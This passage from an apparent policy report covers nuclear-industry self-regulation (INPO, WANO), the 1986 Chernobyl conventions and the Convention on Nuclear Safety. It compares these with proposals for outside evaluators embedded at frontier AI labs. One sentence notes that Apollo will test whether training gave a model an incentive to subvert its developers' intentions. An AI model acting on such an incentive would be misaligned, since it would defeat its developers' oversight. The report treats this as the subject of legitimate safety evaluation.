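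Poor ratings can also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, reads the evaluation reports for anything that affects whether to insure a plant. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. As a last resort, INPO can suspend a member, which would make insurance hard to get, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

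### Peach Bottom

INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the Peach Bottom case in a letter that Austin forwarded. In December 1984 INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant and told the company's two most senior executives. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5. At the meeting that followed, management was so defensive that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. Pate then met the executives privately in April 1986. That October INPO saw some improvement at the plant and improved the rating from 5 to 4.

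On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had placed on each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's managers, who did not fix the problem. At least one person interviewed in the utility's own investigation described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or had rubber-band fights.

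INPO had been warning about the plant for 27 months without getting its management to change. Nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that INPO's inspectors had discovered the sleeping, perhaps because crews know when an inspection team is in the building. The NRC had also been slow. Its officials criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. But unlike INPO, the NRC could stop the plant from earning money.

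The shutdown strengthened INPO's position, because the company now needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's directors that its recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the changes were unlikely to last. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 in September. In December the company resisted showing INPO its internal investigation and gave way only after Pate insisted.

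In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate blamed corporate management and pointed out that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, both left within a few months, and the NRC let the first of the two reactors restart in April 1989.

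Peach Bottom was one of several such cases. In the same period, the NRC listed nine reactors at five sites that were shut and needed its approval to restart. INPO had been inspecting all five sites for years.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

American plants got much better. By INPO's figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and by 2007 the median was above 91 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, fell from about six a year per plant to none at most plants. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven.

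It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every American operator has belonged to it from the start and there are no non-members for comparison. Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which credited INPO with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC's new requirements on training and control rooms came in over the same years. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and selling many plants to a few large companies had raised output by about 10 per cent. Some of the worst performers also closed, which improved the average. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

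INPO didn't need to cause much of the improvement to be worth its price. Its 2007 budget of $81.6 million came to about $800,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs at full power for one percentage point more of the year produces an extra

0.01 × 8,760 hours × 1,000 MW = 87,600 megawatt-hours

which is worth about $2.6 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. A chief executive who cared nothing for safety would still have had reason to pay the dues.

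The clearest failure came in 2002 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977. Workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed a weak safety culture, which its evaluations are supposed to detect. It also said in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, its lowest rating, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have been rated 5 in the years when the corrosion went unnoticed.

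### WANO, the world version

After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, with a structure much like INPO's. According to *Our History*, an account of INPO's origins, WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and its more than 120 members run over 430 reactors. WANO sends teams to review plants and circulates reports of mishaps. In the United States it works through INPO, and as of 2007 a WANO review replaced an INPO evaluation at each plant about every six years.

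The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has much less influence over its members outside the United States than INPO has over American operators. Those members answer to different governments, some of which own the plants and are reluctant to embarrass them, and no single insurer reads all the reports. Reviews were voluntary at first. WANO's members agreed to a review of every plant every four years only after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, whose operator, Tokyo Electric Power, was a member. WANO shows that peer review can work across borders, but also that much of INPO's influence came from American institutions.

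### Proposals for an INPO of AI

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies build their own version of INPO. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he is not a neutral judge of its record. He argues that people use "regulation" to mean two different jobs: finding out what the new risks are and how to avoid them, and punishing companies that break rules. INPO does the first. He would start with a few large firms working in the United States that together control most of the frontier market, and let others in later.

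Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October article for Live Science, also presents the nuclear industry as a model and calls the AI firms hostages of one another. Bhardwaj worries that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, which gives each firm a reason to relax its own standards. The utilities in 1979, by contrast, had a reason to police one another because they feared that one careless owner would bring down the rest. Both pressures exist in AI, but an AI equivalent of INPO would work only if the fear of a shared disaster were the stronger of the two.

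Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a related plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asks each frontier lab to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. He cites bank supervisors as the precedent, not INPO. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

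By mid-October six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Two other organisations have more limited arrangements, and one of them, Accenture, has an obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it.

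OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

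Unlike INPO's inspectors, embedded evaluators do not work for competitors, so one lab learns little from the inspection of another. They also intend to publish, and METR and Apollo have to negotiate over what they can reveal, whereas INPO gets frank answers by keeping its reports from the public. Victor thinks embedded evaluators lack INPO's independence, which is a fair criticism as long as each lab chooses its own evaluators.

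### What INPO had that AI labs lack

Attempts to copy INPO have not always succeeded. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, independent of the industry's lobbyists. The oil companies instead set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group. INPO, by contrast, does not campaign for nuclear power, because doing so would damage its credibility. Even an independent body for AI would lack several advantages that INPO had.

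Competition is the most obvious difference between the nuclear and AI industries. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies that bought their reactors from a handful of manufacturers, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how to maintain a pump. Frontier labs sell rival products that they design themselves, and an engineer on loan from a competitor could leave with the training method that gives a lab its lead. Victor accepts that few firms would lend their key people, but argues that enough top engineers worry about AI safety to fill a permanent staff if the pay is good enough. INPO's members also kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors, while keeping their costs and marketing data private. Safety information is harder to separate from commercial secrets in AI, because what a lab regards as a trade secret may be what an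 evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

The labs also have no equivalent of NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer. If one lab's AI agent does expensive damage, the others do not pay, and no common insurer reads their safety reports. Labs could set up a mutual insurer, or a law could make them share liability, but an insurer would have trouble pricing a loss that has never happened. For now, the advocates rely on the labs' shared reputation. Amodei says every frontier lab should act as if OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it. Victor doubts that any incident so far has been bad enough to produce a serious system of self-regulation.

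INPO could also rate plants because operators broadly agreed that a well-run plant rarely shuts down unexpectedly and has a crew that follows procedures. Nobody has a comparable list for training an AI model. The questions are still basic. One claim Apollo will test in its work at OpenAI is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions. A defender of the proposal can answer that INPO also wrote its criteria as it went along and began rating plants only in 1983. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, similarly says that labs should work out standards together while legislation is pending. But even INPO struggles when designs vary. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit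 to rules developed for large conventional plants.

The largest gap is the lack of a regulator like the NRC. No American agency licenses frontier models, so none can withdraw a licence, and the White House Accord that the leading labs signed in September is voluntary. Victor says the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, and that fear of intervention is part of what makes self-regulation work in other industries. He says the big firms will have to build the consortium themselves. Even the executives at Peach Bottom, who had good reason to fear a regulator, put off INPO for more than two years.

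In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved closer to the nuclear arrangement by proposing a law whose five principles include embedded evaluators. If such a law also let an agency stop a lab from training or releasing a model, a critical report could have the force that Pate's letter had in 1988. If no agency has that power, a lab that dislikes its evaluator's conclusions can choose another evaluator.

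## Chernobyl and the notification and assistance conventions of 1986

The reforms after Three Mile Island applied to American reactors, whose owners answered to an American regulator. Chernobyl sent fallout into countries that had no authority over Soviet reactors, and their governments first learned of the accident from their own radiation monitors. Within five months, they and the Soviet Union agreed on two treaties. The Early Notification Convention requires a state to promptly report a nuclear accident that could affect another state. The Assistance Convention sets the terms on which states ask for and give help in a nuclear or radiological emergency, including emergencies that do not involve a reactor, such as the theft of a medical radiation source.

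### From the explosion to the first announcement

Unit 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986. That morning the plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact. A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy premier, arrived in the evening and soon learned that it was not. On Sunday afternoon the authorities evacuated nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, by bus, after telling them to pack for about three days. Soviet newspapers and national broadcasters reported nothing about the accident on either day.

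At about 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm. Managers suspected their own reactors and sent most of the staff away, but they found no leak, and the ground outside was radioactive too. Other Swedish stations soon measured the same fallout. Its mixture of isotopes pointed to a damaged reactor, not a bomb, and weather records showed that the air had come from the south-east. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked the Soviet nuclear authorities whether there had been an accident, and officials denied knowing of one.

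At 9 p.m. Moscow time that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion, the television news programme *Vremya* broadcast a statement of a few sentences. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the victims were receiving help, and that a government commission was at work. It did not give the date of the accident, any radiation figures or any advice to other countries.

Forsmark is about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, and the fallout set off the alarm there within about 54 hours, so it had travelled at an average speed of at least

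1,100 km ÷ 54 h ≈ 20 km/h

Contaminated air moving at 20 kilometres an hour reaches a border 200 kilometres away in ten hours. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid best if people take it shortly before they breathe in radioactive iodine or within a few hours afterwards. A warning that comes after nearly three days is too late for people in most neighbouring countries to take it in that period, though it can still help those countries keep contaminated milk off the market.

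Shcherbina later blamed the delay on a failure to realise how large the accident was and that contamination would cross Soviet borders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). This may explain the silence on Saturday, since the plant's managers had misinformed Moscow, but it does not explain the silence on Monday. By then, the commission had evacuated a town and Swedish diplomats had told Soviet officials about the fallout.

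### The official cause changes

The Soviet government was much more open in August. From 25 to 29 August, a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the accident to more than 500 specialists at the IAEA in Vienna, and disclosed enough to impress many Western experts. The delegation put most of the blame on the operators, who had switched off safety systems and pulled too many control rods out of the core. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the IAEA, largely accepted this account in its September 1986 report, INSAG-1.

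The Soviet leadership had already privately discussed the reactor's design faults at a Politburo meeting in July. New Soviet studies made these faults public after 1990, and in 1992 INSAG revised its conclusions in INSAG-7. The revised report put much more weight on the design, especially the control rods, whose graphite tips could briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. Engineers had seen this effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl.

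INSAG-7 also withdrew some of the charges against the crew, though it still faulted the way they ran the test. The Soviet delegation had stressed that the crew ran the reactor at very low power, but no rule then forbade this. The crew did break a rule by letting the reserve of inserted rods fall to the equivalent of about 8, when the minimum was 15. But the control room had no convenient instrument for tracking that number, and nobody had told the operators that a low reserve could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

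Foreign experts therefore worked for several years from an explanation that suited the Soviet government, which had supplied it. The IAEA had to rely on what the Soviet Union chose to provide. The inquiries into Three Mile Island had also made mistakes, but their investigators could question witnesses and inspect the plant without the permission of the people they were investigating.

### Old guidelines and a quick negotiation

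Most of the ideas in the two treaties were older than the accident. From 1959, the IAEA had a plan for helping member states after radiation accidents, according to *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's overview in the agency's bulletin. In 1963 it signed a mutual assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and in 1967 it sent its members model agreements. Some neighbouring European countries signed agreements on notification and assistance from 1977.

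The IAEA then published two sets of voluntary guidelines, one on emergency assistance in 1984 and one on reporting accidents with effects across borders in 1985. The United States had proposed action in 1981, but its delegate recalled five years later that other governments had not been ready for binding agreements. The Soviet Union helped write the reporting guidelines but failed to follow them. When asked what difference a treaty would have made in April 1986, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told reporters that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

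Australia proposed the two agreements in early May 1986, and West Germany pressed for special meetings of the IAEA's governing bodies. On 14 May, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power. A week later the agency's board decided to convene a drafting group, and the secretariat prepared texts for it. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both treaties on 26 September without a vote, and 50 countries signed them immediately.

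The Early Notification Convention came into force only a month later, on 27 October, because it needed the consent of just three states, which they could give by signing. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987.

Countries that depended on nuclear power had their own reasons to hurry. In the IAEA record of the special session, one delegate warned that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake. Blix said he found "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's 113 members. A duty to report accidents could reassure voters without requiring changes to any reactor. Governments did not adopt a treaty on how safely states must run their plants until the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. The drafters also worked by consensus, so they dropped anything an important government firmly refused.

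### Nuclear weapons and the threshold for reporting

The drafting group argued hardest about nuclear weapons. India and six other states, including France and Japan, wanted states to report any nuclear accident that could affect the health of people in another country, whatever its source. The United States objected on national security grounds. Its expert argued that weapons accidents were too small a danger to the public to need detailed rules, and said that until the day before the final meeting he had been under instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

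The chairman, a Dutch ambassador, found a compromise on the last day. Under a new article 3, states "may notify" other accidents. Spain had threatened to stay out of a treaty that did not cover every kind of accident, and Iran had threatened to block the consensus, but both accepted the new wording. India also accepted it, but complained of "congenital defects". At the special session, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all pledged to disclose a weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

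The drafters had almost as much trouble agreeing on when the duty to report should begin. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that it should also apply whenever a state took emergency measures to protect its own population. A big advantage of this test is that an evacuation can be observed, while a forecast of harm abroad is a matter of judgement. The Soviet Union would have had to report by the time the buses left Pripyat on 27 April 1986, more than a day before the television announcement. But a government that neglected its own citizens would have nothing to report under this test.

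Some experts objected that the proposal went beyond the group's instructions, and the group did not adopt it. The Dutch expert accepted the final text on the "implicit understanding" that the treaty would cover an accident that set off a large emergency response outside the plant, but the treaty contains no such provision. In September the Netherlands asked states to report such accidents voluntarily, and the conference passed the idea to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

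The final wording refers to accidents of "radiological safety significance". Switzerland's expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so they would probably disagree about this phrase too. Canada and Portugal also wanted a clearer definition. Australia urged states to report in case of doubt, while France said a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security.

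These worries extended beyond the Soviet Union. During the talks, officials in the West German state of Saarland complained that France had been slow to tell them about a fire at the Cattenom plant, six miles from the border. France said the fire was minor and had lasted 15 minutes, according to *Chernobyl’s Legacy*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the time.

### The Early Notification Convention by article

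Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on submarines and warships. It also covers fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources for medicine, industry and research, and the radioactive power supplies of spacecraft.

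The duty to notify applies to an accident at one of these facilities only if it meets two conditions. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could affect safety in another state. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island would probably have fallen outside the treaty under the second condition, because even people living near the plant received tiny doses.

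Article 2 requires the state to notify the countries that may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith". It can contact those countries directly or through the agency. The first message gives the nature, time and location of the accident. Further information must follow "promptly", and article 5 lists it:

- the facility involved, and the known or suspected cause;
- the type and quantity of radioactive material, and how high it rose;
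- the weather, with forecasts;
- radiation measurements and measures to protect the public;
- how the release is likely to develop.

The state has to provide only what it has at the time, and it can mark information as confidential. It must also answer follow-up questions from affected states, as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass on what it receives, but doesn't give it any power to investigate or to declare that an accident has happened. Article 7, which may be the most useful in practice, requires every party to name a contact point that is available around the clock, so that officials know whom to call about an accident.

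The convention sets no deadline in hours, whereas the rules the NRC adopted after Three Mile Island require a plant to notify the agency within one hour of declaring an emergency. The convention also sets no penalty for failing to notify. A state that thinks another has broken the treaty must first try to negotiate, and after a year either side can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both when it joins, and Indonesia's expert announced during the drafting that his country would do so.

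The notification convention's biggest weakness is that the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it could affect other states. That state has the best information but also the most to lose from an announcement, and if it decides that no danger will cross its border, it does not have to notify its neighbours. An international body that could declare an accident notifiable would reduce this problem, but it would need its own access to the plant, which no government offered in 1986. Blix defended the convention as "the common denominator that was achievable today".

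Most of the world's governments have joined the Early Notification Convention. An IAEA list from September 1993 shows 68 parties. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations. They include every state with an operating nuclear power station. North Korea, which makes plutonium in a reactor at Yongbyon, signed in 1986 but is not on the list. The Assistance Convention has fewer parties, with about 110 in 2016.

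### The Assistance Convention and its terms

An offer of foreign help in an emergency raises questions about who will command the visiting team, pay for it and take responsibility if it does damage. The Assistance Convention, also reproduced by the Centre for International Law in *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), settles most of these in advance.

Under article 2 of the assistance convention, a state can ask any other party or the IAEA for help, even if the accident happened in another country. It can also ask other states to treat patients or take in evacuees. A state that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help, but it may refuse. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could send. The IAEA later organised these offers into a register called the Response and Assistance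 Network.

The requesting state directs the operation on its territory, and the visiting team's leader supervises the team's people and equipment. The assisting party may help for free or ask for reimbursement, and must consider the needs of developing countries when deciding. Visiting staff are immune from arrest and lawsuits for what they do on duty and pay no local taxes on that work.

Article 10 puts most of the legal risk on the country that asked for help. If a foreign team clearing contaminated debris accidentally knocks down a warehouse, the host government can't sue the team and must deal with the warehouse owner's claim. If the team's crane is destroyed, the host government must pay for that too. The only exception is wilful misconduct.

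Argentina's expert thought this disregarded ethical principles and compared the text to a commercial service contract. Luxembourg's expert objected that a state could cause an accident, help a neighbour clean up the fallout and then charge it for the help. Luxembourg had no reactors but was close to the Cattenom nuclear plant in France, and by August 1987 it had signed only the notification treaty. The American expert argued that the United States would find it easier to offer help if states accepted all the rules. A government that might be sued abroad has a good reason to keep its specialists at home, and rich countries with many specialists would be the most likely to be sued.

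The drafters allowed states to reject the immunities and the liability rules in whole or in part, or to exclude cases of gross negligence. Many governments used these options or added other statements. By the end of 1996, the reservations, declarations and objections to the two treaties took up 24 pages of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997). A helper may therefore have to check which terms the receiving state has accepted before it sends anyone. But the options helped to bring in reluctant states, including Argentina, which joined in January 1990, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*.

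### How states have used the treaties

Brazil made the first request under the Assistance Convention, after an accident with a radiotherapy machine rather than a reactor. In September 1987 two men took part of the machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia and sold it for scrap. It contained caesium-137 powder that glowed blue, and people passed the powder around among friends and relatives. The authorities found out only on 29 September, 16 days after the theft. Four people died within weeks, and tests found contamination on or in 249 people. Brazil had signed the convention but not yet ratified it when it asked the IAEA for help, and specialists came from several countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States.

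Later requests often involved lost sources as well. In the winter of 2001–02 three men in Georgia found two hot metal canisters in a forest and used them to keep warm. The canisters were Soviet-era heat sources filled with strontium-90. Georgia asked the IAEA to help recover them, and hospitals in Paris and Moscow treated two of the men. The convention works well for accidents like these, which cause no diplomatic embarrassment, take weeks of work, and usually require equipment the government lacks.

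Fukushima was a harder test of both treaties. Japan informed the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake, and television coverage soon made the accident impossible to hide anyway. But the agency acknowledged in its 2015 report on the accident that it had difficulty communicating with Japan's official contact point at first. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information. Japan accepted IAEA monitoring teams and a large amount of help directly from the United States.

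The United States also reached its own conclusions, and on 16 March it advised its citizens to leave the area within 80 kilometres of the plant, while Japan had ordered evacuation within 20 kilometres. In early April the plant's operator began to release more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it in advance. The convention required a warning only if the water could affect safety in another country, and it was initially up to Japan to judge whether it could.

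In the autumn of 2017 laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in used reactor fuel. No government reported a release. France's radiation safety institute traced the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals and estimated that 0.1 to 0.3 petabecquerels had escaped. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded from more than a thousand measurements that the ruthenium probably came from a plant reprocessing used fuel in the southern Urals. Mayak, a large Russian complex, fits this description, but Russia's nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident there.

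The doses in Europe were harmless, so even if the release came from Mayak, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release. The French institute thought that a similar accident in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. The Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal would have covered a release on that scale, provided that Russia took such measures.

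The weapons problem arose again on 8 August 2019, when an explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry first attributed the explosion to a liquid-fuelled rocket engine and denied any harmful release, although radiation briefly rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Two days later Rosatom admitted that the test had involved a radioactive power source. An American official later told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

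If he was right, the missile's reactor would arguably fall under article 1, since the treaty covers any reactor, wherever it is. But foreign stations measured no dangerous fallout, so Russia again had grounds to say that the treaty did not apply. The 1986 pledge on weapons accidents would not have helped either, because it too covers only accidents likely to affect a neighbour. In both Russian cases the neighbours wanted to know what had happened, but the convention entitled them to be told only if they were in danger.

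### Europe's stricter system and independent monitoring

The European Community adopted something close to the rejected proposal in December 1987. Under its system, now called ECURIE, a member state that decides to take measures to protect its population in a radiological emergency must notify the European Commission and the member states that may be affected. The Commission forwards the alert to all the others, which must then report the measures they take and the radiation levels they find. Argentina's expert had complained in 1986 that the drafters of the global treaty had dropped a similar duty for affected states to share their measurements. All 27 members of the European Union now take part, as do Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia.

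Stricter rules did not prevent mistakes. The first alert came on 4 June 2008, when cooling water leaked inside Slovenia's Krško plant and the operators shut the reactor down. No radioactivity escaped, so Slovenia reported more than the rules required. But it sent some neighbours a form that labelled the event an exercise, and Croatia, whose border is about 15 kilometres from the plant, received no direct message. Many Croatians heard the news from foreign media. The Community's task in 1987 was also easier than the IAEA's, because the Community had only 12 members, with a common court and close ties, and didn't have to include the Soviet Union.

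Governments have also built more radiation monitors, so they depend less on one another's honesty. West Germany set up a dense national network after Chernobyl, and European countries now share readings from thousands of stations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for another 80 stations around the world that can detect traces of radioactive material. Most of these stations are already operating, although the treaty is not yet in force.

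Monitoring makes a large release much harder to keep secret, and a government that expects others to find out has less reason to stay silent. But a country can interfere with monitoring stations on its own territory. Two Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data two days after the Nyonoksa explosion, and two more stopped a few days later. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary.

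Instruments also detect fallout only after it arrives. On 28 April 1986, Swedish scientists could work out that a reactor had failed and roughly where, but not whether it was still burning or how much more it would release. Their government needed that information to decide what people should eat and whether to keep them indoors.

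## International safety rules and liability after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The notification and assistance conventions of 1986 apply once an accident has begun. Some governments also wanted binding rules on how states build and run reactors, foreign inspectors to check compliance, and compensation from the country where an accident starts.

### The calls for binding standards in 1986

By 1986 the IAEA had published about 60 advisory codes and guides on reactor safety. Only nine of the 30 governments that answered a 1983 survey had officially endorsed them or made them mandatory, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 briefing by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The IAEA also ran Operational Safety Review Teams of 10 to 15 experts, who examined a plant for about three weeks at a government's invitation, but that government could keep their report private.

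After Chernobyl, Austria wanted international inspections of reactor safety, similar to the IAEA's inspections for nuclear weapons material. At the opening of the agency's special session in September 1986, the Austrian foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, argued that a country could no longer treat the siting of a reactor as its own affair (*Record of the First Plenary Meeting*, IAEA, 1987). He asked for universal safety standards, checks that states obeyed them, and a role for neighbouring countries from the planning stage. Austria also submitted a draft resolution to the IAEA conference, asking states to consider binding standards that the agency's own staff would verify.

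Austrians had voted against nuclear power in 1978, so binding safety rules would have placed no burden on Austria. They would have applied to 21 working reactors in West Germany, but its environment minister, Walter Wallmann, also wanted to make the IAEA's recommendations mandatory and have every state accept regular visits by the agency's review teams. Finland supported binding standards too. The Soviet Union proposed an agreement under which countries would follow the agency's technical recommendations.

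Britain and the United States were the most explicit opponents. The British energy secretary, Peter Walker, said that an international inspectorate was impossible because reactors differed too much and inspectors would not share a language and needed to be permanently near the plants. He suggested that the IAEA review national inspectorates instead. The American ambassador to the IAEA called safety standards and inspections "jealously guarded national prerogatives". The State Department also feared that negotiators would settle on the "lowest common denominator" and that inspections would be too expensive.

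The objection about cost was weak. The IAEA spent $38 million on its weapons-related inspections in 1986. If safety inspections had cost twice as much, the bill would have been

$76 million ÷ 396 reactors ≈ $190,000 per reactor per year

American utilities later paid about four times that for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The worry about low standards was more reasonable, because a government could point to a weak international minimum when critics asked it to do better. But a minimum would not have stopped the United States from keeping stricter rules, and it might have improved the worst plants. No redesign of the scheme could have met the objection about sovereignty.

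In November 1986 a working group of more than 170 experts from 48 countries concluded that mandatory international rules were unnecessary and recommended more visits by the review teams. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) found that the teams had examined 61 of the world's 412 reactors by September 1991. At six or seven reactors a year, the teams would have needed about 60 years to visit every reactor once. The hosts chose which reactor to show, and the teams had seen only 13 of the 61 operating Soviet-designed reactors, the type that most worried foreign experts.

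### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

As the Soviet bloc collapsed, Western officials learned more about its reactors, and the idea of a binding treaty revived. An IAEA conference in September 1991 asked the agency to outline one. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996.

The treaty covers civilian nuclear power stations on land. Each party must have safety laws, a licensing system, and a regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. It must also make the operator primarily responsible for safety, assess sites and designs, and prepare for emergencies. These duties are binding but set almost no numerical requirements. For example, the treaty does not specify how high a seawall must be or how long a plant must survive without electricity. The IAEA's standards are more detailed, but they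 remain voluntary.

Article 6 covers reactors that already existed when the treaty took effect. A state must review their safety and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot bring a reactor up to standard, it must plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when choosing the date. The government that depends on the reactor's electricity therefore decides both whether the reactor is safe enough and, if it is not, how long it can keep running.

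Every three years or so, the parties meet to review one another. Beforehand, each state submits a report on how it meets its duties, and the others send written questions. At the meeting, the states divide into groups, where each state presents its report and answers further questions. The group can record a challenge for the state to address in its next report. The debates are confidential under the treaty.

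In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) explains that when many states raise the same concern about a country's report, it signals that the country may need to change its practice. The country's regulator can use that signal at home to ask for money or more independence. But a review meeting cannot inspect a plant, order a repair or impose a penalty, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a state. Reviewers also rely mostly on the state's own report.

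In its 2010 report, Japan asserted that it had "ensured implementation" of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but Hibbs judges that it was falling short of the convention's standards on regulatory independence and plant siting. The meeting to review the report opened on 4 April 2011, after three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had melted down.

### Compulsory reviews and the Action Plan of 2011

After the Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. In June 2011 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested a narrower plan in which IAEA teams would review one in ten reactors, chosen at random, over three years. That would have meant about 43 visits, far too few to supervise the industry, but any reactor could have been chosen. Under the existing system, governments invited the review teams, so a government with a badly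 run plant could invite them to a better one.

China, India and the United States rejected compulsory measures as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Amano's staff revised the proposal several times that summer and removed the random visits. Eco-Business' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reports that the third draft stressed more strongly that the proposal was voluntary. The final version encouraged each country with nuclear plants to host at least one review in the next three years, according to Solar Daily's *UN nuclear chief calls for post Fukushima action*. In the same article, diplomats mainly blamed the United States and China for the changes.

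About 30 countries had nuclear power stations, so the voluntary plan could have produced nearly as many visits as Amano's if they had all taken part, but the visits would no longer have been a surprise.

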